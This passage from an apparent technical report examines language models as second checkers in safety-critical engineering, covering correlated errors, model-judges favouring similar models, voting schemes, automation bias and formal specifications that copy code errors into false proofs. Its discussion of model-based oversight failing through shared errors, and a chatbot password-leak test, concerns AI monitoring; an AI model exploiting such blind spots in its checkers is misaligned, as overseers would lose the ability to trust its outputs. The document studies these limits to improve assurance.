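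A loop therefore needs a limit on retries and a way to handle the cases it fails to solve. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (Chen, Babikian and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop with both. It decides whether a set of requirements on a piece of text, such as an email address, can all hold at once. The language model either proposes a text that meets them or answers that none exists, and small programs test the answer. If the loop runs out of retries, it returns "unknown". It can also return the best answer so far, which engineers doing safety-critical work should treat as a draft.

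In this system, the language model also writes the programs that test its answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these programs may be wrong. If the model misreads a requirement, it could plausibly repeat the mistake in both the answer and the test, and the wrong answer would then pass.

### Why two checks miss the same defects

Two checks can miss the same defects without any contact between them, simply because some defects are harder to find. Suppose that half of the defects are easy and each check misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each check misses 55%. The average miss rate is 30%, as before. If two such checks were independent, one would expect both to miss 30% × 30% = 9%. But the calculation has to treat the two halves separately:

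both miss = ½ × 0.05² + ½ × 0.55² = 0.1525

The pair misses 15.25% of the defects, so it leaves about 3 defects in the 1,000 sheets instead of 1.8. When a defect gets past one check, the other misses it 51% of the time instead of 30%, because 55 out of every 60 such defects are hard ones.

Eckhardt and Lee made this argument in 1985 about programs that different teams write from the same specification. In general, for two checks that find the same defects hard,

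both miss = m² + the variance of the miss rate across defects

In the example, the variance is 0.25² = 0.0625, the gap between 9% and 15.25%. Since a variance can't be negative, independence is the best case for two checks of the same kind.

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification without working together, and each version ran on a million test inputs. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of those inputs, far more than expected if the versions failed independently.

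Two different kinds of check can together miss more or fewer defects than independence predicts. A covariance replaces the variance in the calculation and measures whether the two checks tend to miss the same defects. Suppose the engineer misses 5% of one half of the defects and 35% of the other, an average of 20%, while the model misses 5% and 55% of the same halves, an average of 30%. Together they miss 1.95 of the 20 defects, compared with 1.2 under independence. If the model's two miss rates are swapped between the halves, they miss only 0.45.

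The best argument for pairing an engineer with a model is that each may catch defects the other misses. A model may do the tedious work of comparing every number on a sheet with the supplier's data sheet, while the engineer notices that a bracket looks too thin for its load. This is only a possibility until someone measures it. Both will still miss a defect that neither can see, such as a wrong load when neither has the supplier's data sheet.

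### How much language models' errors overlap

The evidence points clearly towards different language models making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

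These percentages measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. A figure of 60% therefore does not mean that both models miss the same 60% of defects. When the only verdicts are pass and flag, two wrong verdicts on the same sheet always agree, so the measure cannot show how often both models are wrong. It does suggest that the models make mistakes for similar reasons.

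Buying the models from different companies only somewhat reduces the overlap in their errors, and a team can't tell from the company name how different its second checker is. Kim and colleagues found more overlap between models from the same company or with the same underlying design, but also between more accurate models, even when both company and design differed. Two models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

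Shared errors matter most when one model checks another's work. In the same study, judging models overrated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related bias when they had nine models judge other models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects real accuracy, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for it. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model did better, getting 51%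 right compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

Goel and colleagues also report that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. The models in both studies are now old, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judging models. By the same correction as for repeated runs on one defect, the ten judges are equivalent to only 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than five. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better than another when a corrected analysis did not. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which nine leading models were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Weighting the votes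 to account for shared errors recovered at most 11% of what the panel had lost.

Using a different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of grader. Even at high effort, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and the errors stayed correlated with each vendor's more expensive models. Some of this might come from people disagreeing about the right grade or from unwritten grading conventions, but the data were not enough to separate these causes from habits the models share.

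All of these studies used exam questions, essays or similar material, so their numbers can't be used in a calculation about stress sheets. None of them measured the overlap between a model's errors and an engineer's. They do justify treating agreement between models as weak evidence. Tan draws that conclusion for safety-critical engineering, and would require a team to measure how agreement relates to correctness before relying on it.

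### Does failure fall exponentially with more checks?

If checks fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so ten checks that each miss 30% of defects would together miss about six defects in a million. Some published claims for stacking model checks rely on this kind of reasoning.

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) gives the most explicit version. In its method, n copies of a model vote on each output, and a generator tries again if fewer than k approve. With one copy, the formula for the failure rate is the retry formula above. With more copies, m and 1 − f become the probabilities that at least k copies approve a bad output and a good one, respectively. Watts and Sokol prove that, with well-chosen n and k, the failure rate falls exponentially as the cost rises. Using the more cautious of their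 two estimates, they calculate that reducing the failure rate to one in a trillion would cost 109 to 160 times as much as a single unchecked output.

The measured improvements were much smaller. With six copies and at least four approvals required, wrong answers to a maths problem fell from 62% to 15.6%, and leaks of a secret password by a chatbot fell from 22% to 3.2%. Each test covered 1,000 accepted outputs. Even if none had failed, that would only show that the failure rate was below about 0.3%, so the one-in-a-trillion figure is an extrapolation.

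The proof assumes that the output with the highest approval rate is a good one. If the model approves some bad output more often than any good one, extra votes favour the bad output. The table uses invented rates to show how much this matters. The generator is wrong 20% of the time, and the loop accepts a sheet only if every check passes it. Each check flags 10% of sound sheets, independently of the other checks, and misses 30% of defects on average. The cases differ only in how the misses are spread over the defects.

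| Checks that must all pass | All defects equally hard | Half missed 5% of the time, half 55% | A tenth always missed, the rest 22% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 0.09% | 6.7% |

*Wrong share of accepted work, illustration only.*

In the middle case, the failure rate still falls exponentially, though much more slowly, because the checks approve even a hard defect less often (55%) than a sound sheet (90%). In the last column, the failure rate falls up to the third check and then rises. Each further check rejects another tenth of the sound sheets but none of the defects that the model never detects, so those defects make up a growing share of what gets through.

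It takes repeated runs of a check to distinguish these columns, since all three start at 7.7%. If the three runs of Farrag's reviewer on 141 missing design decisions had been independent, all three would have missed about 8 of the same decisions, but they missed the same 43. Repeating that check would not have reduced the miss rate below about 30%.

Watts and Sokol found that their assumption held in both of their tests. But each test used many responses to a single prompt. One prompt was a question about the roots of a quadratic equation, and the other was a trick message to the chatbot. An office that generates sheets for hundreds of different parts would need the assumption to hold for every part. Watts and Sokol accept that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible outputs is enormous, and advise anyone with a high-stakes use to run their own experiments.

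Their password test also weakly confirms that uneven difficulty raises the failure rate. The predicted rate was 2.2% when all bad outputs were treated as equally likely to be approved and 4.2% when the estimate allowed for differences. The measured rate was between the two.

The maths test suggests that giving checkers different information from the generator might reduce shared errors, even when both are the same model. The generator had given in to a user who insisted on a wrong answer. The checkers were useful because they saw only the problem and the final answer, so the user's insistence could not influence them.

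### Measuring the overlap

For an engineer and a model, the overlap comes down to one number, which is the model's miss rate on the defects that the engineer misses. Suppose it is 60%, twice the model's overall rate. Then

defects left = N × d × m(engineer) × m(model, where the engineer misses) = 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.4

The model still misses 6 of the 20 defects, but 2.4 of these are among the 4 that the engineer misses, compared with the 1.2 expected if their errors were independent.

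To measure this, the team gives the same defective sheets to its engineers and to the model, and neither sees the other's verdicts. With 200 seeded defects, results that match the example would look like this:

| | Engineer finds the defect | Engineer misses the defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Model finds it** | 124 | 16 |
| **Model misses it** | 36 | 24 |

The model also misses 24 of the 40 defective sheets that the engineer misses, or 60%. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be 12. The table should include only defective sheets, because adding sound ones would mostly show that both checkers pass sound work.

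To express the overlap as a single figure, Goel and colleagues describe a measure called error consistency, which an earlier study of image recognition introduced:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the table, the two checkers agree on 148 of the 200 defects, or 74%, counting those both find and those both miss. Independent checkers with the same miss rates would agree on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, so k is (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.32. A k of 0 means the checkers agree no more often than they would by chance, and a k of 1 means they always agree. This measure is useful for comparing candidate models, but the safety calculation uses the number of defects both miss, which is 24.

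The simplest way to get a bound is to treat the pair as one checker that misses a defect only when both do. It missed 24 of 200, or 12%, and the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is about 16.5%. On the 1,000 sheets, the pair would therefore leave at most 3.3 defects, compared with an estimated 4 for the engineer alone. This improvement is smaller than the one calculated by assuming independent misses. The test needs as many defects as it would for a single checker, so 29 defects without a joint miss would show that the pair misses fewer than 10%.

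The model and the engineer might overlap very little on unit errors and almost completely on missing load cases, so a project where load cases are the main concern should not rely on the average overlap. Several engineers should take the test, because a model that catches what one engineer misses may miss the same errors as another.

Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar approach for panels of models. A team uses a small set of trusted examples to estimate each model's accuracy, find shared mistakes and choose a voting rule, then applies that rule to new work. In their results, the better voting rule depended on whether errors were shared by most of the panel or concentrated in a smaller group.

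Without such a test, the team knows only that the number of defects both miss is between 0 and 4, because the engineer misses 4 and the model misses 6. To be cautious, the team would have to assume in its safety argument that the model misses all 4 defects that the engineer misses, and so give the model no credit.

There is a shortcut that needs no known defects, but it fails in the dangerous direction. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times, and software inspectors have borrowed the method:

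estimated total defects = (found by engineer × found by model) / found by both

In the example with 60% overlap, the engineer finds 16 defects, the model finds 14 and both find 12.4. The estimate is 18.1 defects in total. Since the two have found 17.6 between them, that leaves only about 0.5, but 2.4 actually remain. The method assumes independence, so shared errors make it underestimate the number of remaining defects. It may still be useful as a warning, because if it predicts many remaining defects, there are probably even more.

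If the measured overlap is too high, changing what the model sees or does may help more than switching to a slightly more accurate model. Farrag, for example, added the conversation behind the design document. For the bracket sheet, the engineer could review the calculation as written while the model only compares the inputs with the supplier's data sheet. The team would then repeat the joint test, because the earlier overlap figure was measured under a different arrangement.

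## Keeping engineers' own checking effective

The calculation for the 1,000 sheets assumed that the engineer would still miss only 20% of the defects when a model also checks the sheets. This may be its weakest assumption, because an engineer who knows about the model's check may search less carefully, or search mainly where the model has flagged something.

### How many defects people miss

Reviewers miss many defects even when they work without a model. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 quality issues in 12 short programs and had 29 developers review them. Developers who worked without help found a median of 50% of the issues, even though the reviewers were experienced and the longest program had only 528 lines. Most of the issues made the code harder to maintain rather than incorrect, so this result does not give a miss rate for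 safety defects.

Academic reviewers can do far worse. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. Conference reviewers have to judge novelty and significance as well as correctness, so an engineer who only has to check a calculation should do better.

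Reviewers of real projects also leave some issues unmentioned. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's comments with those of human reviewers on 179 code changes. ChatGPT's comments included many issues that the human reviewers had not mentioned, and about 40% of these were meaningful.

The nuclear industry has long estimated human error. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), its best-known reference, was written for the US nuclear regulator and first issued as a draft for comment. Its error rates are a poor substitute for measuring an office's own engineers, because they are more than 40 years old and an operator who confirms that a valve is closed does a different job from an engineer who looks for a missing load case. Searching a calculation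 for a wrong assumption is almost entirely cognitive, and a later paper from Sandia National Laboratories, where Swain and Guttmann worked, argues that analysts increasingly need to model the more cognitive aspects of human performance.

The nuclear methods are more useful as a warning that a second checker may repeat the first one's errors. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, which covers one method of quantifying human failures, includes an adjustment for a second checker's dependence on the first. Analysts were therefore already correcting for errors shared between people before anyone proposed a language model as the second checker.

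### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated tool's verdict, or on the lack of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. Complacency, which is closely related, is monitoring a system less carefully because it has usually been right. If a model passes a defective sheet, an engineer who doubts the sheet but drops the doubt because the model passed it shows automation bias, while one who skims the sheet because the model is usually right, and so never doubts it, is complacent.

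Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Their accuracy was roughly 80%, but fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestion was wrong. In another study cited in the review, recruiters who assessed résumés with the help of a better AI system read less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one. A more accurate checker could therefore make an engineer's own checking worse.

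Having people research an answer before they accept it may not be enough to prevent this. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, showed people long answers from GPT-4 and let them investigate the claims online. The participants became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong.

In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 participants recruited online questions that were hard for non-experts. GPT-4 answered 75% of these correctly, and the participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not overall. An office could likewise ask the model for the best case that a sheet is defective and the best case that it is sound. An engineer who knows the part may judge these arguments better than the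 non-expert participants did.

### An experiment on assisted code review

Tufano and colleagues also tested what happens when reviewers start from a model's comments. Developers reviewed some programs without help, some starting from a GPT-4 review, and some starting from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote the content of these complete reviews themselves but told the developers that a tool had generated them.

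GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from these reviews finished with a median of 50%, the same as those who worked alone. If they had kept the model's 42% and found half of the remaining 58%, matching the rate of those who worked alone, they would have finished with about 71%. This estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median, and because the issues GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find.

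The assisted developers mostly commented on places that the model had already marked. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the unaided group, although a typical review covered about as much code in both groups. The unaided reviewers looked in different places from one another. An office that gives two engineers the same model's comments may therefore lose part of the benefit of having a second person check the work.

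The developers were good at accepting correct comments, and when the list was complete, they usually reported everything on it. They had difficulty with the issues GPT-4 left out, which included a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16. The assisted reviews contained more issues on average, 11.8 against 7.7, but the extra ones from GPT-4 were less severe than the planted ones. The developers saved no time, even with the complete list, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

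The experiment was too small to show that assistance makes no difference. Tufano and colleagues' statistical model is compatible with GPT-4's comments halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted issue. A reviewer who finds 50% of the issues alone could therefore find anywhere from 33% to 67% with the comments. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. A newer model would probably list more of the defects, but that wouldn't necessarily make reviewers search the rest of the code any better.

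### Where people did better with a model

Across many kinds of work, people usually do better with AI than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. If results were normally distributed, the average assisted result would be better than about 70% of unaided ones.

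However, in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than whichever of its members was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, had found a similar shortfall of 0.23 with mostly older AI systems. In that analysis, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, pairs beat the better member by 0.46 when the person was better at the task and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was.

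If the model is an extra check, its benefit should be judged against the engineer working alone, and the average results for that comparison are encouraging. The comparison with the better member of the pair matters when deciding whether to replace one checker with another. Neither average can be used as a miss rate, because the studies measured speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and their results varied widely. In addition, AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the human audits of their work were small.

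The most relevant positive result for safety work comes from *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025). Eight practitioners used a language model to raise doubts about safety arguments, and added about 32% of its doubts to their own. Roughly 30% of the doubts came only from the model and 23% only from the people, so each found some that the other had missed. Viger reports no comparison group that worked without the model, and nobody knows how many valid doubts both missed, so the study can't show how much the model improved the final arguments.

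Some evidence from daily work also suggests that people keep reviewing. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found no significant fall in human comments per code change after a company introduced an automated reviewer. The number of comments is only a rough guide to how carefully people search, since they can write just as many comments about less important things.

### The break-even rule

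A model that catches some defects can still make the combined check worse if the engineer's own search gets worse. The model reduces the number of surviving defects only if

m(engineer with the model) × m(model, where the engineer misses) < m(engineer alone)

Suppose the engineer misses 20% of defects when working alone but 40% when the model also checks, and the model misses 60% of the defects the engineer misses. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. In the example with 20 defects, they would miss 4.8, compared with 4 for the engineer alone.

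Dividing the engineer's 20% by the model's miss rate gives the highest miss rate the engineer can have before the pair becomes worse:

| Model's miss rate on what the engineer misses | Engineer's miss rate at break-even |
|---|---|
| 30% (independent misses) | 67% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 100% | 20% |

*Illustration only, for an engineer who misses 20% alone.*

The two factors on the left can rise together when the engineer relies on the model. If the engineer searches mainly where the model has raised flags, the defects the engineer overlooks will mostly be those the model missed. In the extreme case, the engineer looks only at flagged sheets and misses the same 30% of defects as the model, so the overlap is 100% and 6 of the 20 defects remain.

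If the engineer will see the model's output in daily use, an overlap figure from a test in which the two worked separately is therefore too optimistic. The rule also assumes that the engineer acts on every correct flag, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research in which people discounted an AI system's advice when it was right. Each correct flag that an engineer dismisses leaves another defect in the work.

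The direct way to allow for all of this is to run the real arrangement on seeded sheets, do the same with engineers working alone, and compare how many defects get through. But distinguishing a 24% miss rate from a 20% one at the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power) would take about 1,700 defects in each group, which few offices could manage. They can use a smaller test to detect a large drop in the engineers' performance, but otherwise need an arrangement that makes such a drop unlikely.

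### Who has to justify what

Graydon and Lehman doubt that human error is enough reason to expect a person with a model to do better than a person alone. They argue that supervising a model is a different task from doing the work, and that nobody knows how well people supervise. In their view, the hard part of a safety argument is the thinking, which no tool can take over. Automation could make that thinking harder to do well and more tempting to cut short. It might also save little money, because mostly typing is left to automate. They want experiments on how well people supervise models before anyone relies on them to do so.

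In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), Robin Bloomfield, a safety researcher at City St George's, University of London, says that engineers now have to justify using AI, and expects that in future they will have to justify not using it. He distinguishes work that is hard because it builds an understanding of the system from work that is hard because the documents are long and complex. A tool could take over the document work without harm, but taking over the work that builds understanding would defeat much of the purpose of a safety case, which is to show that its authors understand the system.

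Bloomfield shares many of the sceptics' worries. He used ChatGPT and Gemini to look for weaknesses in the safety evidence for one project and found the second opinion useful. They found the general type of weakness he considered most important, but neither identified the specific one. He warns that such tools can reduce scrutiny, overwhelm engineers with minor points and replace their own thinking.

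The two positions differ mainly over the default. If unaided engineers miss half of the defects of some kind, and engineers working with a model miss a quarter in tests, an office that keeps the old method should have to explain why. But the evidence has to come from testing the engineer and model together. Improving the model does not resolve Graydon and Lehman's objection, because a more reliable model may be harder to supervise attentively. For now, their demand for experiments seems right wherever engineers would search less themselves. Bloomfield's expectation is already plausible for a model that runs after the engineer has finished a full review, because that use puts much less of the engineer's work at risk.

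### Choosing an arrangement

The arrangements differ in how much they protect the engineer's own search, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Arrangement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Model first, then engineer | Tufano and colleagues tested it against unaided review and found no gain in planted issues |
| Engineer first, then model | Viger's practitioners found the model especially useful after a first pass, but he reports no comparison with the reverse order |
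| Flags shown, passes never shown | The complete lists that Tufano and colleagues used were of this kind, but they contained every planted issue |
| Engineer and model check different things | Better results on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, without proof of cause |
| A limit on the number of flags | None of these studies varied it |

#### The order of the checks

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the model's review only after the reviewer has submitted comments. The model's flags then can't steer the reviewer's first reading, and any correct flag adds to what the reviewer has already found. This seems the best default, though a reviewer who expects a second check may still read less carefully.

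Developers may not like having to review code themselves before seeing a model's review. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that gave its review at the start and one that answered when asked. Developers generally preferred the review at the start, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The trial compared only preferences, and getting the review at the start could also do more to narrow developers' own search for problems.

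A written rule is unlikely to keep engineers from consulting the model early. Kim and colleagues studied a large machine learning conference that banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited use. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using one. Of those allowed limited use, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, often because of workload or because they were unsure where the limit was. An office should therefore set its software to withhold the model's findings until the engineer has recorded a verdict, although an engineer could still paste a sheet into another model.

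#### Showing only flags

If software shows its flags before an engineer has searched a sheet, hiding its "pass" verdicts does little by itself, because the engineer can still read the absence of a flag as a pass. Hiding them does leave the engineer without a verdict to cite as a reason for skipping the sheet.

#### Splitting the work

The engineer can check the method on the bracket sheet and leave the inputs to the model. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, measured against both people alone and whichever of the person or the model did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

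The break-even rule is simpler for a class of defects that the engineer no longer looks for. The engineer now misses all of them, so the model's miss rate for that class must be lower than the engineer's previous miss rate. A team can measure both rates directly. It should expect some additional loss, because the engineer no longer notices other defects while looking for these.

#### Limiting the number of flags

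In the 1,000-sheet example, 14 of the model's 112 flags are correct, so an engineer reads seven sound sheets for every defective one. Real tools can be about as noisy. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a study in which 17 professional developers used a security tool on their own companies' code and found only 18% of its alerts useful without significant problems. Engineers who meet this many false alarms may start dismissing flags, including correct ones, without reading them.

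Capping the number of flags can also discard real defects. If the software picks 56 of the 112 flags at random to show, it drops about 7 of the 14 that mark real defects, and the model's effective miss rate rises from 30% to 65%. A cap works only if the model ranks its real findings above its false alarms, which the team can check on its seeded sheets. Otherwise, giving the model a narrower task that produces fewer false alarms is safer.

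## Asking the model for evidence that a deterministic tool can check

In the 1,000-sheet example, engineers have to read 112 flags to find 14 defects. They could skip many of the false alarms if the model had to support each flag with evidence that a program can test. For a defect in code, the model would supply an input meant to make the code fail, and a script would run the code on that input. If the code did not fail, the script would discard the flag before an engineer saw it.

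A pass is harder to support this way. The model can help produce a formal proof that the code is correct, but the proof is only as useful as the statement it proves.

### Why a counterexample needs no trust in the model

Suppose that a brake controller must release pressure when wheel slip reaches 20% or more. This invented function contains a mistake:

```c
/* slip in whole percent, 0 to 100; returns 1 to release pressure */
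int release_pressure(int slip) {
    return slip > 20;
}
```

A model flags the function and gives a counterexample: for a slip of 20, the function returns 0, but the requirement calls for 1. Anyone can run the function with that value and compare the result with the requirement. This check exposes a false counterexample, so it doesn't matter whether the model reasoned well or guessed.

Now suppose the model reports no defect and lists four tests, with slips of 0, 10, 30 and 50. An engineer repeats them and all four pass, but the defect is still there. To accept the report, the engineer has to trust that the model would have considered a slip of 20. For this function, a script could instead try all 101 possible values. A function with two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion combinations, so only a proof can cover them all.

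Demanding counterexamples therefore reduces false alarms but not misses. It can add misses, because a model may flag a real defect but fail to construct an input that triggers it. A team can keep these flags by sending them to an engineer on a separate list.

### Soundness and fidelity

To prove something about the function, a verifier needs a formal specification. This consists mainly of a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result. Here are three possible postconditions in ACSL, a specification language for C:

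```c
ensures \result != 0 <==> slip >= 20;    /* faithful to the requirement */
ensures \result != 0 <==> slip > 20;     /* copied from the code */
ensures \result == 0 || \result == 1;    /* true, but too weak */
```

A sound verifier cannot prove the function correct under the first postcondition, but it can under the other two, and both proofs are valid. However, those two postconditions lack fidelity, which is how well a formal specification captures what the original requirement meant. A precondition can also hide the defect, for example by excluding a slip of exactly 20.

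| What the model supplies | What the tool establishes | What someone still has to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | The code gives this result for this input | The requirement calls for a different result |
| Tests | The code gives the expected results | The expected results are right, and the tests cover enough |
| Steps of a proof | The steps do prove the stated property | The property is the right one |
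| Formal specification | The code meets the specification | The specification is faithful to the requirement |

A model can help with the least risk in the third row. Proofs about loops need invariants, facts that stay true each time the program goes round the loop, and these are hard to find. The verifier checks every invariant before using it, so a wrong one can make the proof fail but cannot make a false statement pass. Tan notes that some solvers also produce a certificate that an independent program can check, so engineers don't have to trust the solver either.

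No comparable check exists for fidelity, meaning whether the formal version of a requirement translates the original correctly. In Tan's framework, someone with authority approves the formal version, but Tan treats that approval as a record of a decision, not as proof of fidelity.

### Specifications that copy the code's mistakes

Models do write specifications like the second one above. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that people wrote for programming contests. They gave three models a program and its requirement, without revealing whether the program was correct, and asked for an ACSL specification. Frama-C, a verifier for C, then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

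For an incorrect program, a faithful specification should make the proof fail. Each model produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs. Most of the others did not lead to a false proof either, because Frama-C could not read the specification or failed to prove it for some other reason. The dangerous cases are the incorrect programs that Frama-C proved "correct":

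| Model | Correct programs proved (of 500) | Incorrect programs proved (of 903) | False proofs in which the specification followed the code's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 (25%) | 33 (3.7%) | 27 (81.82%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 (15%) | 83 (9.2%) | 48 (58%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 (16%) | 69 (7.6%) | 36 (52%) |

In the remaining false proofs, the specification was too weak. An automatic method separated weak specifications from copied errors by running each specification against test cases, and it agreed only moderately with human judgement. But the people who classified 50 specifications per model also found more copied errors than weak specifications for all three models. The specification was supposed to be independent of the code, so a copied error is the kind of shared error that makes two checks miss the same defects.

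GPT-5.5 has a miss rate of only 3.7%, but a pass is weaker evidence than that suggests because only 25.2% of correct programs pass. As with retries, a pass multiplies the odds that a program is wrong by the miss rate divided by the share of correct programs that pass. This ratio is about 0.15 for GPT-5.5 (0.037 / 0.252) and about 0.63 for GPT-5.4-mini. If 5% of programs were wrong before the check, 0.8% of the proved ones would be wrong with GPT-5.5 and 3.2% with GPT-5.4-mini. Programs proved with GPT-5.4-mini would therefore be only a little safer than unchecked ones.

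False proofs were most common for the simplest programs. Of the 72 incorrect programs without branches or loops, Frama-C proved 29 with GPT-5.4-mini's specifications and 9 with GPT-5.5's. Of the 307 incorrect programs with nested loops, it proved 4 and 0, respectively. However, it also proved almost none of the correct programs with nested loops, so the lower rate of false proofs is mostly due to Frama-C failing to prove such programs whether or not they were correct.

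#### Why it is hard to hide the code

One possible remedy is to have the model write the specification without seeing the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried this with the correct programs, giving the models only the requirement and the function's name and inputs. Frama-C proved 9% of the programs, compared with 18% when the models saw both the requirement and the code, and 23% when they saw only the code.

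One of the problems shows why including the requirement can make a proof harder. It defines a pattern of cells step by step, adding the neighbouring cells each time, and asks for the number of cells. The correct program uses the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and Frama-C proved the program at once. When it was also given the requirement, it wrote a step-by-step definition that was arguably more faithful, but Frama-C could not complete the proof. A team that chooses a model by how many proofs succeed will therefore tend to favour models that copy the code into the specification.

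A compromise is to derive the expected behaviour from the requirement first and show the model the code afterwards. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this workflow with up to three rounds of repair, guided by Frama-C's messages and a language model's judgement. Across the three models, the share of incorrect programs with a faithful specification rose from 25% to 29%, and the share of correct programs proved rose from 18% to 24%. For GPT-5.5, though, the repair rounds slightly reduced the number of faithful specifications for incorrect programs. The model could still rewrite the postcondition after seeing the code. The study did not test a stricter version that freezes the postcondition and lets the model add only invariants.

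#### Formal evidence against an informal check

HoarePrompt did better without any proof. The model follows the program step by step in plain language and then gives a verdict. On a smaller set of 557 programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the incorrect ones. A pass therefore multiplies the odds of a defect by about 0.07, half the figure for a Frama-C proof based on the same model's specification. HoarePrompt also did better with the other two models.

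The published comparison makes the formal method look worse than this. It gives a "false positive rate" of 74% for GPT-5.5's specifications, which matches the share of incorrect programs for which the model wrote no faithful specification. A reader might take it as the share that got through, but Frama-C proved only 3.7% of the incorrect programs.

Contest problems are short and unusually precise, so engineering requirements could be harder to formalise. But Wang, Chen and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the results.

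### SpecVerify on aerospace software

In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) used material closer to real engineering, 58 requirements for nine aerospace control systems from Lockheed Martin. Each system had 41 to 251 lines of C. In their tool, SpecVerify, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns a requirement into a semi-formal description and then into assertions, which are conditions that must hold at a given point in the code. The model checker ESBMC then searches for an execution that violates them.

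For 46 of the 58 requirements, the properties were logically equivalent to those that engineers had written by hand for CoCoSim, a NASA tool. The other 12 included two requirements that the model misunderstood and two for which it left out an assumption. SpecVerify finished verifying 27 requirements, the same number as CoCoSim. Thirteen of these belong to a system that the paper marks as training cases for all the tools. Excluding that system, SpecVerify finished 14 of 45, or 31%. Most of the incomplete cases ran out of time. ESBMC explores executions only up to a chosen number of steps unless an induction argument extends the result, so "no violation found" may apply only within that limit.

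The handwritten properties contained mistakes too, so agreement with them is not quite the same as fidelity. In one property, the CoCoSim team had connected a constant 0 where the logic needed "+1", so the verification ignored inputs above 50.

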